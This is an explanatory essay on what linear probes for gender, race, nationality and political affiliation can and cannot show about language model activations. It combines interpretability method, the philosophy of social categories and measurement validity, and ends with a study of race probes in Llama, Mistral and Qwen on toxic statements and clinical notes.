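# What linear probes for gender, race, nationality and political affiliation show about language models

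## How a linear probe reads a category from a model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers use probes to test whether a model's internal state carries information about a property of the text, such as the parts of speech in a sentence or the truth of a statement. Some have trained probes to classify texts or users by gender, race, nationality or political affiliation. People disagree about what these categories mean and who belongs in them.

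*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. The researchers trained probes to read a user's gender from Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They used two language models to write 2,400 conversations in which a user plays a man or a woman, and labelled each conversation with the gender its prompt had asked for. After training on four fifths of the conversations, the probes labelled 94 per cent of the remaining 480 correctly. The researchers had also started with a non-binary label, but dropped it because the generated texts and the resulting classifiers confused it with sexual orientation.

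Chen and colleagues took that 94 per cent as evidence that the model holds a "user model", an internal representation of the person it is talking to. A sceptic could reply that so many words in the conversations reveal the user's gender that any classifier with access to the text would do about as well. To decide between these interpretations, we need to know what a probe takes as input and how it gets its weights.

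### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in Llama-2-Chat-13B it has 5,120 entries.

Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list; each adds its output to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as follows:

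activation after layer ℓ = the token's starting list + everything that attention and the MLPs have added in layers 1 to ℓ

Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so information that enters early can remain in the sum even if no later layer uses it, and a probe may detect it. Attention also moves information between tokens, so the activation at the last token can carry traces of the whole conversation.

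A researcher has to choose a layer and a token, or average over tokens. Chen and colleagues appended the words "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and took the activation at the last word, just before the model would name a gender. The probe's accuracy there partly measures how well the model can guess when prompted. The probe was 91 per cent accurate at the end of the user's own message, without the added words.

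Linear probes read activations with a weighted sum, an approach justified by the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a vector in activation space. The component of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of probes and of interventions along single directions. They also list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. It therefore cannot be assumed to hold for gender or race. If a linear probe fails, the model may still represent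 the information in another form, and even a successful probe may have found only one of several representations.

The practice goes back to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) extracted a "gender direction" from the differences between ten word pairs such as "she" and "he". The positions of occupation words along the line from "he" to "she" had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were. The team then deleted the gender direction from words that should be neutral.

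### Two ways of finding the weights

A linear probe computes a score, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation value by its weight, sums the products and adds b. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. The weights w also give the direction in which the score rises fastest.

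The more common way to find w is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The alternative is the difference of class means, which needs no fitting and is calculated by subtracting the average activation of the other texts from the average for texts with one label. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression optimises the classification of every training activation.

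The two can differ, as an example with four invented texts shows. Each text's activation has only two values. The first value rises with the length of the text and is also higher for texts labelled "female", while the second rises only with length.

| Text | Label | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Class means: 2h₁ − 6 | Logistic regression: h₁ − h₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | male | (0, 0) | −6 | −1 |
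| B, long | male | (4, 4) | 2 | −1 |
| C, short | female | (2, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| D, long | female | (6, 4) | 6 | 1 |

The male mean is (2, 2) and the female mean is (4, 2), so the difference of class means is (2, 0). With the cut halfway between the means, that probe gets B and C wrong, because a long male text has a larger first value than a short female one. Logistic regression without a penalty finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts length from the first value, and gets all four texts right.

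The second value has the same average in both classes and can't predict gender by itself. The probe still gives it as large a weight as the first value, because it cancels noise that the first value also contains. Someone who read w as a description of how male and female texts differ inside the model would wrongly conclude that the second value is related to gender.

Real models show the same gap, though not everywhere. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured it for 150 probes on reasoning tasks. It compared the probe weights with the pattern by which activations varied with the score, which was almost identical to the difference of class means. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The weights also shifted more than the means when the training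 questions changed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two methods gave nearly the same direction for compassion (cosines of 0.98 and 0.99). Their directions differed more for honesty (0.80) in the model whose honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows how the difference of class means relates to the direction that logistic regression finds. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the difference of class means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activation values vary together within a class. The two directions are therefore the same if the values vary independently and by equal amounts, and they diverge as shared variation grows.

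With either method, a probe's accuracy on its own training data shows little about the model. Chen and colleagues fitted 5,120 weights to 1,920 training conversations, which is enough weights to fit almost any labels, even random ones. "Decodable" therefore always means that the probe can predict the category on texts outside the training set. Careful researchers also run control tasks, which measure how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels.

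### Scoring a probe

Accuracy depends on where the cutoff between the labels is set. Many papers instead report the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for "female" gives three women's texts the scores 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and two men's texts the scores 0.4 and −1.5. Of the six pairs of one woman's text and one man's text, the woman's text scores higher in all except −0.3 against 0.4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table above, the class-means probe has an AUC of 0.75 and the logistic probe an AUC of 1.

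The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score or doubling the gaps between them doesn't change it. This is a weakness when we want to know what contributes to a score.

### Changing activations

A probe reads the model's activations without changing them. To learn whether a direction affects the output, researchers intervene in one of three ways while the model runs.

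Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. In the table, adding (2, 0) to the male texts A and B produces exactly the activations of C and D. Adding the logistic direction (1, −1) to A produces the activation (1, −1), which the logistic probe scores as female although no text in the table has that activation. A direction that classifies well can steer the model poorly, as Marks and Tegmark found with true and false statements in Llama-2-13B. Both kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well, but steering along the difference of class means moved the model's true-or-false answers 77 to 90 per cent of the way to the opposite answer, while steering along the logistic direction moved them only 13 to 19 per cent (both sets of probes were trained on statements about cities). In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap largely closed.

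Removing a direction means deleting each activation's component along it, or setting that component to a neutral value. Deletion replaces h with h − (h·w / w·w) w. Removing the class-means direction in the table leaves A and C both at (0, 0) and B and D both at (0, 4), so no classifier could recover the label. Removing the logistic direction, which predicts the label best here, moves C to (1, 1) and D to (5, 5) and leaves A and B in place, so a new probe would still reach an AUC of 0.75.

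Patching copies activations, or their component along a direction, from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second output shifts towards the first, the copied part contained information that affects the output. Removal tests whether the model needs the information. A null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, behaviour may stay the same if the model has a second copy elsewhere. Steering can also be ambiguous, because one intervention can change several features at once.

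### Four claims that need separate evidence

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place probes among the methods that start from a human concept and look for parts of the network that correspond to it. The researcher supplies the categories, so a probe with two labels can return only those two, whatever distinctions the model encodes. The sentence "the model represents gender" can also mean at least four different things.

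A model might sort job applications into "invite" and "reject". A researcher might then train a gender probe on that model, using letters in which most of the women apply to be nurses and most of the men apply to be roofers.

The first claim is that gender is *decodable*, meaning that the probe predicts the label on new letters. Even if it does so with an AUC of 1, its score may also depend on the applicant's trade, which is a correlated attribute (a property distinct from the target that often occurs with it). *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example in which a letter earns 1 point if the applicant is a woman and half a point if the job is nursing. Women applying as nurses score 1.5, women applying as roofers 1, men applying as nurses 0.5 and men applying as roofers 0. Every woman ranks above every man, so the AUC is 1, as it would be if the score ignored the trade.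 Yet changing "nursing" to "roofing" in a woman's letter lowers her "gender" score by a third.

A score is *valid* if it varies with the category it is named after and not merely with correlated attributes. The researcher collects new letters in which men and women apply for both trades equally often, retrains the probe, and finds that the score now varies with the applicant's gender and not with the trade. A valid score may still not reflect real differences between the groups when the probe is applied to other things. Suppose the researcher runs bare job titles through the model and "accountant" scores far towards the male end, while labour statistics show that half the country's accountants are women. The arrangement of job titles is then not *faithful*, because it does not match outside data on how the groups differ, even though the probe is valid.

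Suppose instead that the job titles do line up with the statistics. The researcher removes the direction, then steers along it both ways, and every "invite" and "reject" stays the same. On this evidence, the sorting does not depend on the direction, so the information is faithful but not *used*. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reported a similar result in a real model. Probes trained on prompts signed with men's or women's names recovered the gender of the name with an accuracy of 0.72, well above chance, although the names had no effect on the model's outputs. Styles of phrasing associated with men or women could be decoded with an accuracy above 0.96, and they did change the outputs.

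Showing that a direction affects a model's decisions also doesn't show that the direction is a valid measure of gender. Steering along the first, invalid direction would probably change who gets an invitation, because half of what it encodes is the applicant's trade, which a model sorting job applications should consider. It would then be true but misleading to say that "steering along the gender direction changes hiring decisions".

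*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether the text of the Llama-2-Chat conversations is enough to identify the user's gender without a language model. Garg trained a classifier on counts of words and character sequences in the same conversations. Its accuracy was 0.92, and the probe's published accuracy of 0.94 lies within its margin of error. Chen and colleagues had taken the rise in the probe's accuracy at deeper layers as a sign that it was not simply picking up the raw text. That argument is much weaker if the raw text is enough. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0.76 when Garg trained it on conversations generated by one of the two models used and tested it on those generated by the other, so it had partly relied on the generating model's style. Because the role-played users were meant to reveal their gender, Garg concludes that the probe's accuracy can neither establish nor rule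 out that Llama-2-Chat has a model of the user.

The better evidence in the original study comes from steering. Chen and colleagues asked the model 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and got two answers to each, steering the model towards "male" for one and "female" for the other. When they steered with the probes trained at the end of the user's message, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the steering in 93 per cent of cases. The figure was 80 per cent with the probes trained after the prompt about gender, although those probes were better at reading gender. Steering along these directions therefore does affect what the model writes. The experiment does not show whether the directions represent the user's gender or the topics and phrasings that two language models produce when told to write as a man or a woman, because every probe was trained on conversations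 those two models wrote.

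## What labels for race, gender, nationality and party refer to

Chen and colleagues took their gender labels from the prompts that generated the conversations. Other researchers take labels from people's self-descriptions, names or official records. These are different rules for labelling texts, and two of them can put the same person in different groups. What a probe measures depends on the labelling rule and on what kind of thing the category is.

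### What "socially constructed" means

A category is socially constructed if people's laws, customs and ways of treating one another create it or fix its boundaries. Citizenship and party membership are clear cases. Nobody would be a Brazilian citizen, for example, if there were no Brazilian state. Race and gender are harder cases because many people take them to be facts about bodies.

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, separates three ways of asking what gender is. One can ask what people mean by the word, or which kind of thing, if any, their use of it tracks. One can also ask what purpose the concept serves and then choose the definition that serves it best. Haslanger, a philosopher, takes the last course, and her purpose is to fight injustice. On her definition, a person is a woman if:

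- people regularly observe or imagine bodily features that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction;
- the dominant ideology of her society treats those features as fitting her for positions that are in fact subordinate; and
- this plays a part in her actual subordination.

A man meets the same conditions, but with a male role and privilege. A group is "racialised" if its members meet parallel conditions, in which bodily features suggest ancestry in some part of the world and lead to subordination or privilege. By this test, Italian and Irish people in the United States were once racialised but no longer are.

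The definition has the odd consequence that a female whom nobody subordinates because of her sex is not a woman. Haslanger accepts this, and thinks feminism should work for a day when there are no more women, though there will still be females. She notes the philosopher Jennifer Saul's objection that such definitions are useful for neither semantics nor politics. No collection of texts comes with labels for "woman" in Haslanger's sense, because labeling them would require finding out how society treats each writer. A probe trained on stated gender measures something else, so its accuracy can't support or undermine her account.

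Kwame Anthony Appiah is more sceptical about race. Haslanger opens her paper with his remark that "there are no races". His reason is that people have expected race to explain looks, character, ability and culture all at once, and no inherited property does. He still accepts that racial identities exist, because people apply labels such as "Black" to themselves and others, and these labels shape their lives.

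Ian Hacking, another philosopher, called this kind of classification "making up people". People learn how others classify them and may live differently or demand a different classification, so both the category and its members change. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) take from Hacking the point that people could have constructed these categories differently and can try to change them. For example, Benthall and Haynes (2019) recount in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* that interracial couples pressed institutions to recognise their children as mixed, and from 2000 the US census let people mark more than one race. A language model learns from text written before and after such changes, so a racial term may have more than one meaning in its training data.

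Haslanger (2013) names Philip Kitcher and Robin Andreasen among the philosophers who hold that race is biological as well as social. For most of history people had children with others who lived nearby, so populations on different continents came to differ slightly in how common many gene variants are. Software that sorts people by genetic similarity alone can recover groups that roughly follow the continents. Someone who thinks race is partly biological can say that races are these lines of descent, and that people had false beliefs about them, just as they once believed whales were fish.

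Constructionists accept the gene frequencies but deny that everyday labels follow them. Haslanger notes that "Black" covers different people in Brazil and the United States. US courts have also been inconsistent. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who came from Japan, ruling that he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, from Punjab, whom it accepted as Caucasian but ruled was not white. Biological realism is more widely accepted for gender than for race. Many people use "woman" to mean an adult female, and Haslanger leaves room for sex as a separate category defined by physical features.

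This dispute matters less for probes than one might expect, because a language model that reads only text has no access to a writer's genes or body. Whether realists or constructionists are right, a probe can at best detect traces that ancestry or sex leaves in what people write and in what others write about them.

### One person under several labelling rules

Hanna and colleagues adapt the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of things that researchers call "race". Racial identity is a person's own answer to an open question, while self-classification is the box they tick on a form. Observed race is the race others take the person to be, which may change between a first glance and a conversation, when others learn the person's accent and surname. Reflected race is the race the person believes others see. Phenotype covers skin colour, hair and other features. Hanna and colleagues leave out ancestry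 because geneticists and sociologists have criticised calling it "race", but researchers sometimes label people by ancestry. Desmond and Emirbayer (2009) warn in *What is Racial Domination* that official categories may not match the ones people use in daily life.

Researchers who have only a person's name often guess race from it. According to the lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), about 90 per cent of people with the surname Washington are Black, as are about 75 per cent of people with the surname Jefferson. Labelling every Jefferson "Black" would therefore be wrong for about a quarter of them.

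Different labeling rules can give the same person very different labels. Andrea Krueger, an invented example, grew up in Brazil with a white father of German descent and a mother of African and Portuguese descent. She moved to Florida at 25, became a US citizen and kept her Brazilian passport.

| Category | Labelling rule | Andrea's label |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Her own statement | Woman |
| Gender | First name, looked up in Italian records | Man |
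| Race | Her answer to an open question | "Parda", a Brazilian term for mixed |
| Race | Boxes she ticks on a US form | Black and White |
| Race | A stranger's first impression in Florida | Black |
| Race | The stranger's impression after a conversation | Latina |
| Race | Surname | White, like 97 per cent of Kruegers |
| Race | Ancestry | African and European |
| Nationality | Citizenship | US and Brazilian |
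| Nationality | Birthplace | Brazilian |
| Nationality | Cultural style of her posts in English | American |
| Party | Registration | Republican, to vote in the local primary |
| Party | Last presidential vote | Democratic |
| Party | Office held | None (her school board is non-partisan) |
| Party | Ideology, from survey answers on policy | Moderate |

Only the label from the Italian records is plainly wrong. The others correctly describe different things, so collecting more data won't make them agree. Two papers could each report a "race probe" for the same model, one trained on surnames and the other on self-descriptions, and the two probes could classify Andrea's posts differently.

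Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing the measure of race to fit the outcome being studied. They argue that observed race suits a study of discrimination, while racial identity suits one of voting or political mobilisation. The same reasoning applies to probes. If a researcher wants to know whether a model that screens job applications reacts to Andrea's surname, the label "White" is the useful one, although Andrea would not describe herself that way, because the model is given her surname and not her answer on a form. The surname-based label would be useless for testing whether a chatbot has inferred how Andrea identifies.

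Labeling speeches by the speaker's party gives every text an unambiguous label, but politicians speak for their parties as part of their job. A direction that separates their speeches may therefore reflect slogans and points of procedure, and it may not separate posts by voters registered with those parties.

### Who assigned the label, and when

Machine-learning datasets usually store race as one column with a handful of values. Hanna and colleagues object that this treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a relation between people and institutions that varies with time and place. Their leading example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than white ones, and years of research on algorithmic fairness followed. ProPublica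 took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office assigned those labels, he did not know. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that a person's recorded race can vary between records within a single jurisdiction.

The way labels are assigned can also change. US interviewers decided a person's race through the 1950 census, and from 1960 people reported their own, so the answers came from a different kind of judgement even though the question was still about race.

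Benthall and Haynes conclude from this history that every label in a dataset should carry a note of who assigned it, when and under what circumstances. They say a racial label results from somebody classifying a person at a certain time and place, and that it is a mistake to treat it as "ground truth" about the person. For example, a person of European descent from Latin America can become Hispanic by moving to the United States. For a probe, the note might read "surname, US census frequencies" or "the user's own words in the third message". It would take little effort to write and would let a reader see which row of a table like Andrea's the researchers had used.

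The two papers disagree about whether to replace racial labels. Benthall and Haynes fear that systems that use racial categories will entrench them, and that systems that ignore them will reproduce racial inequality. They propose using an algorithm to find segregated groups from data on appearance, class and origin, without racial labels, and applying fairness corrections to those groups. Hanna and colleagues reply that people do sort one another by race, so a substitute category would not capture what researchers need to measure. They also expect people to read the substitutes as race anyway, as customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results. Researchers who look for unlabelled clusters in a model's activations face the same difficulty. They don't have to choose a labelling rule at the start, but they need one once they name a cluster "Black users".

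### Measuring what nobody can observe

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe these problems using terms from the social sciences. An unobservable theoretical construct, such as political ideology or socioeconomic status, is something a theory refers to that can't be measured directly. Researchers infer it from observable data using a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how the two relate. The simplest model of socioeconomic status equates it with income, which gives too low a score to a wealthy artist who sells little work.

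A poor assumption about what a measurement represents can do harm. Some US health systems used a program to pick patients who would benefit from extra care. The program may have predicted future costs very well, but it used them as a stand-in for future needs. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with comparable needs. In one system that Jacobs and Wallach cite, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

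To build a probe for a social category, a researcher chooses a label to represent the category and then trains the probe to predict that label. Accuracy on new texts measures only how well the probe predicts the label. If the labels came from a list of surnames, a probe with perfect accuracy reproduces the list's errors, including the wrong label for a quarter of people named Jefferson.

Labelling errors are also rarely random. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating sites in which men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by larger amounts. Averaging over many profiles would not remove such an error. Identities stated in text could be skewed in a similar way. If members of one group mention their race mainly when they discuss discrimination, a probe trained on those statements may learn to detect the topic rather than race.

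Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it claims to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) has since applied their scheme to language models that grade other models' answers. For a probe score with the name "conservative", the aspects lead to questions like these:

| Aspect of validity | Question about the "conservative" score |
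|---|---|
| Face | Do the highest-scoring texts look conservative to a reader? |
| Content | Which understanding of conservatism does it cover, and does it cover all of it? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with an established survey scale? |
| Discriminant | Does it follow age or religion more closely than conservatism does? |
| Predictive | Does it predict behaviour that played no part in training, such as a vote in a referendum? |
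| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what political scientists already know about conservatives? |
| Consequential | What happens to people when someone acts on the score? |

In Klein's example of the job letters, the "gender" score lacked discriminant validity because it also rose with nursing. Jacobs and Wallach say that two measures should correlate as much as their constructs are related. Socioeconomic status and race are closely related in the United States, so a measure of status that had no correlation with race would look suspicious. Similarly, if most nurses are women, a valid gender score will be higher on average for nurses' letters, but it should not rise when the same woman becomes a nurse.

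Convergent validity can also mislead, because two probes trained on surname labels will agree with each other even if surnames were a poor choice of label.

Political ideology, race and gender are also contested, meaning people hold different and sometimes incompatible theories of what they are. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers only to state which understanding they are measuring, while one school of measurement would have them settle on a single theory first. Jacobs and Wallach's standard seems right for probes, because the dispute between Haslanger and Appiah is unlikely to be settled soon, and a researcher can still specify an understanding such as "race as strangers infer it from a name".

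### Two mistaken inferences

A direction for race or gender can be meaningful even though the category is constructed. People use words such as "Black", "woman" and "Republican" in regular ways, and they treat the people those words apply to in regular ways. Both leave patterns in text, which a model can learn and a probe can find. Haslanger (2020), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, argues that social kinds depend on us but, like chemical kinds, have to be studied empirically. Economists can be wrong about money, for example, although it exists only by convention.

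A model can have a direction for a category that isn't natural, because it can learn a convention as easily as a law of nature. Star signs, for example, are a convention for dividing up the year. Suppose half the users in a set of conversations mention that they are Scorpios and the other half that they are Leos. A probe would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but this would not be evidence for astrology. Even if no user named a sign, the probe might do a little better than chance, because people mention their birthdays.

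Biological realists and constructionists both expect people to write about race in regular ways, so both views predict equally well that race can be decoded from a model trained on that writing. Decoding it therefore gives no reason to prefer either view.

### Which correlates are spurious?

Few people would object to a gender score that doesn't depend on occupation, since a woman who leaves nursing for roofing is still a woman. Race is harder to separate from its correlates. If living in a certain neighbourhood, speaking a certain dialect and having a certain kind of name are part of being Black in the United States, then a race score that depends on none of them may not measure race.

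People have assigned racial labels partly on the basis of wealth and education. *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race*, a study of US records, compares people whom the Freedman's Bank described in the 1860s and 1870s as having the same light brown skin. It finds that census takers in 1870 were more likely to record them as White or Mulatto if they were wealthier or could read. Among people with light brown skin, self-reported race still varies with income and college completion. Rose (2023) builds this kind of labeling into an economic model in which people use the same visible traits to decide what race someone is and how to treat them.

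Social scientists met the problem when they tried to define racial discrimination as an effect of race. In the standard account of causes, the effect of a treatment on one unit is a difference between two outcomes:

effect on u = Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Here u might be an employer, where Y_t(u) is the employer's decision about a CV from "Jamal Jones" and Y_c(u) is the decision about the same CV from "Greg Baker". The formula requires that everything except the treatment stays the same. Statisticians had long objected that nobody can change an applicant's race without changing the rest of the applicant's life. James Greiner and Donald Rubin answered by treating the employer as the unit and the employer's perception of race as the treatment, since an experimenter can vary what an employer sees.

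Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a bundle of elements, some of which people can change or experimenters can vary, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. A researcher can then measure how people react to one racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen give an example of the second approach. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more of the variation in economic position than racial category does, whereas the category matters more in Guatemala, where Indigenous and Mestizo identities are more evenly spread.

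Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects both solutions. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, wearing white make-up, gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral. Kohler-Hausmann argues that employers do not perceive a neutral candidate with a race added, because race affects what the candidate's other traits mean to them. Her objection would hold even if changing race were practical. She compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect of being Germany as opposed to Uruguay. Once one holds history, language and institutions constant, no Germany remains whose effect one could measure. The formula works only for an attribute with no further social meaning, such as freckles.

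One of her footnotes makes the same point using pregnancy instead of race. An employer dismisses a woman and says the reason is her need for physical accommodations at work, not her pregnancy. But needing those accommodations is part of being pregnant. An analysis that held the need constant and looked for an effect of "pregnancy alone" would clear the employer.

The philosopher Lily Hu has made a similar objection. According to *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), she argues that the idea of switching race on and off without affecting a person's other attributes conflicts with what is known about how race works. Some methods trace the effect of race along separate paths, such as schooling or address, and count only the paths that somebody judges unfair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that these methods still begin by switching race between black and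 white at the top of the causal diagram. The argument matters in law because some Supreme Court Justices define discriminatory treatment as an outcome that race caused, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle view assumes each element keeps its effect when the others change, which won't hold if the category gets its meaning from how the elements fit together. Suppose a name common among Black Americans raises a probe's race score by 0.2 on its own, and a text in African American English raises it by 0.3 on its own, but the two together raise it by 1.5. Then 1.0 of the 1.5 comes from the combination, and no division of the score into a name part and a dialect part is correct. This can happen even with a linear probe, because the score is linear in the activations but the activations are not linear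 in the words. Researchers can test whether the combination matters in a particular model, and where it adds little, the bundle view is a fair approximation.

Such a check would not settle what race is, but researchers can avoid much of the disagreement by claiming less. Kohler-Hausmann grants that studies with matched CVs can produce evidence of discrimination, and denies only that they do so by isolating race. Wasow and Sen call the bundle a "partial solution". Both sides could accept that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" lowered the number of interviews, or raised a probe's score, but they would disagree about calling that change "the effect of race".

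*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) takes a third position, treating race as a high-level summary of lower-level features, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Temperature causes things, even though it makes no sense to ask whether it has an effect apart from all molecular motion. Researchers who take this approach have to state which features make up race and which are merely connected with it, and others can then dispute the list. Where to draw that line remains a question for social theory and, in court, for morals and law.

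Whether a trait such as dialect is evidence for a probe's label or part of what the label refers to depends first on the labelling rule. If the label records how users describe themselves, dialect is only evidence, and a score that puts every speaker of African American English in the same group will misclassify some of them. But dialect and name are part of the basis for a label that records how a landlord would perceive someone who writes to ask about a flat, so a score that left them out would be a poor measure. Neighbourhood may be either evidence or part of that basis, depending on whether the landlord sees the applicant's current address.

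Some correlates are spurious under every theory of race or gender. These include the website a text came from, its length, and the writing style of a particular language model, which Garg's text classifier partly relied on. Researchers can remove these without deciding what race or gender is. For dialect, names and neighbourhood, they would do better to vary each one separately and report how much the score changes, so that readers who define race differently can still use the result.

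## Experiments that decode these categories from activations

For each of the four categories, at least one study has trained linear probes and published its labelling rule, numerical results and some of its controls. The models are open and have three to eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The studies based their labels on the target of an insult, a remark in a medical note, the name at the end of an email, an instruction to write as a British or Chinese academic, or a history of votes in Congress. None of them labels people by what they say about themselves.

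### Race in toxic statements and clinical notes

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for representations of race in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, made by American, French and Chinese companies respectively. They averaged each text's final-layer activations over all its tokens and trained a probe on the averages, with one set of weights per racial group. The probe assigns a text to the group with the highest score. Each set of weights gives a direction for one group, such as "Asian" or "Black".

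Hu and colleagues took their first texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements about minorities. They used about 9,900 statements on 13 target groups. They merged "Asian" with "Chinese" and "Latino" with "Mexican", kept "Black" and "Native American", and dropped the other seven groups. There is no White class. The label records which group a statement is about, not the race of a writer or user.

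The second set was C-REACT, which adds race and ethnicity labels to 17,281 sentences from real clinical notes. Some sentences mention race directly, often in abbreviations such as "AA" for African American. Others contain only indirect evidence, such as that a patient needed an interpreter or came from a certain country. C-REACT has five racial categories, but no patients were labeled Pacific Islander and only three were labeled Native American. The researchers dropped both groups and trained separate probes for direct and indirect mentions of the other three, which were White, Black and Asian.

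| Accuracy on test texts (per cent) | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, four groups | 78.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| C-REACT, direct mentions, three groups | 94.0 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| C-REACT, indirect mentions, three groups | 80.5 | 75.9 | 81.6 |

Picking one of the four ToxiGen groups at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, so those probes clearly learned something, though it may have been simple. Toxic statements often name their target, so a program that searched for group names might do just as well. Hu and colleagues don't report a text baseline of this kind or a run with shuffled labels.

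The probes for direct mentions also had some weak spots, despite their high accuracy. Mistral's probe labelled 91 per cent of the texts correctly, but its macro-F1 was only 0.70. Macro-F1 is the average of the groups' scores, each of which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and every group counts equally, however few texts it has. The gap means the probe did much worse on at least one of the smaller groups.

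The researchers interpreted the directions with a method called the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a large matrix to score every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The logit lens multiplies a probe direction by the same matrix to find which tokens score highest. For direct mentions in the clinical notes, the top tokens for the "Asian" and "Black" directions were group names and places, such as "Asian", "Taiwanese", "African" and "black".

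The "White" direction is much harder to interpret. In Qwen, its top token was the Chinese character for white, but in Llama, the top 20 tokens included "Bread", "Josh" and "Jackets", and none that mean White. The Llama probe may have learned to predict "White" when words for the other two groups were absent. Qwen's "Black" direction from ToxiGen is just as hard to interpret, since its top 20 tokens are mostly computer code and unrelated Chinese words. Such a direction can still classify well, because some of its weights may only cancel noise.

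Indirect mentions gave different directions. In all three models, the "White" direction pointed to Russia, with tokens such as "Russian", "Moscow" and "Kremlin". The "Black" direction pointed to Haiti and the Caribbean, and in Mistral also to Nigeria. Hu and colleagues attribute the Russian result to the data, in which Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients. If most White patients with interpreters had spoken Polish, the same procedure would presumably have found a direction that pointed to Poland. The probe detects languages and countries, which predict the racial label among these patients. Most White Americans speak English at home, so their notes would contain no such cue.

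Hu and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information. They asked each model to choose between White, Black and Asian for patients whose notes contained only indirect cues. Llama called 395 of 537 White patients Asian. Qwen made only 36 errors in total and Mistral 21. Most of these also involved White patients, whom Qwen tended to call Asian and Mistral tended to call Black. A probe on Llama's activations had labelled 80 per cent of such notes correctly, so the model did not use information that could have improved its answers.

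The researchers tried to correct the errors by changing individual neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. In the last four layers, the researchers ranked neurons by how closely their vectors matched a race direction, took the top 20, and kept those whose highest-scoring tokens clearly fitted the group. They then forced these neurons to subtract their vectors by multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that 0.4 and −0.4 would both become −2.

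Hu and colleagues applied this "sign-flip" to the White patients whom each model had most often misclassified. When they flipped neurons found through direct mentions, the original wrong label disappeared in all three models. The answers became correct in all of Qwen's cases, about 80 per cent of Llama's and 75 per cent of Mistral's. When they flipped neurons found through indirect mentions, the models sometimes still gave the old wrong answer. Multiplying by 20 instead of 5 did not help, and 63 per cent of Qwen's answers were then invalid labels. They conclude that the bias is spread over many parts of the network and that flipping a few neurons cannot remove it.

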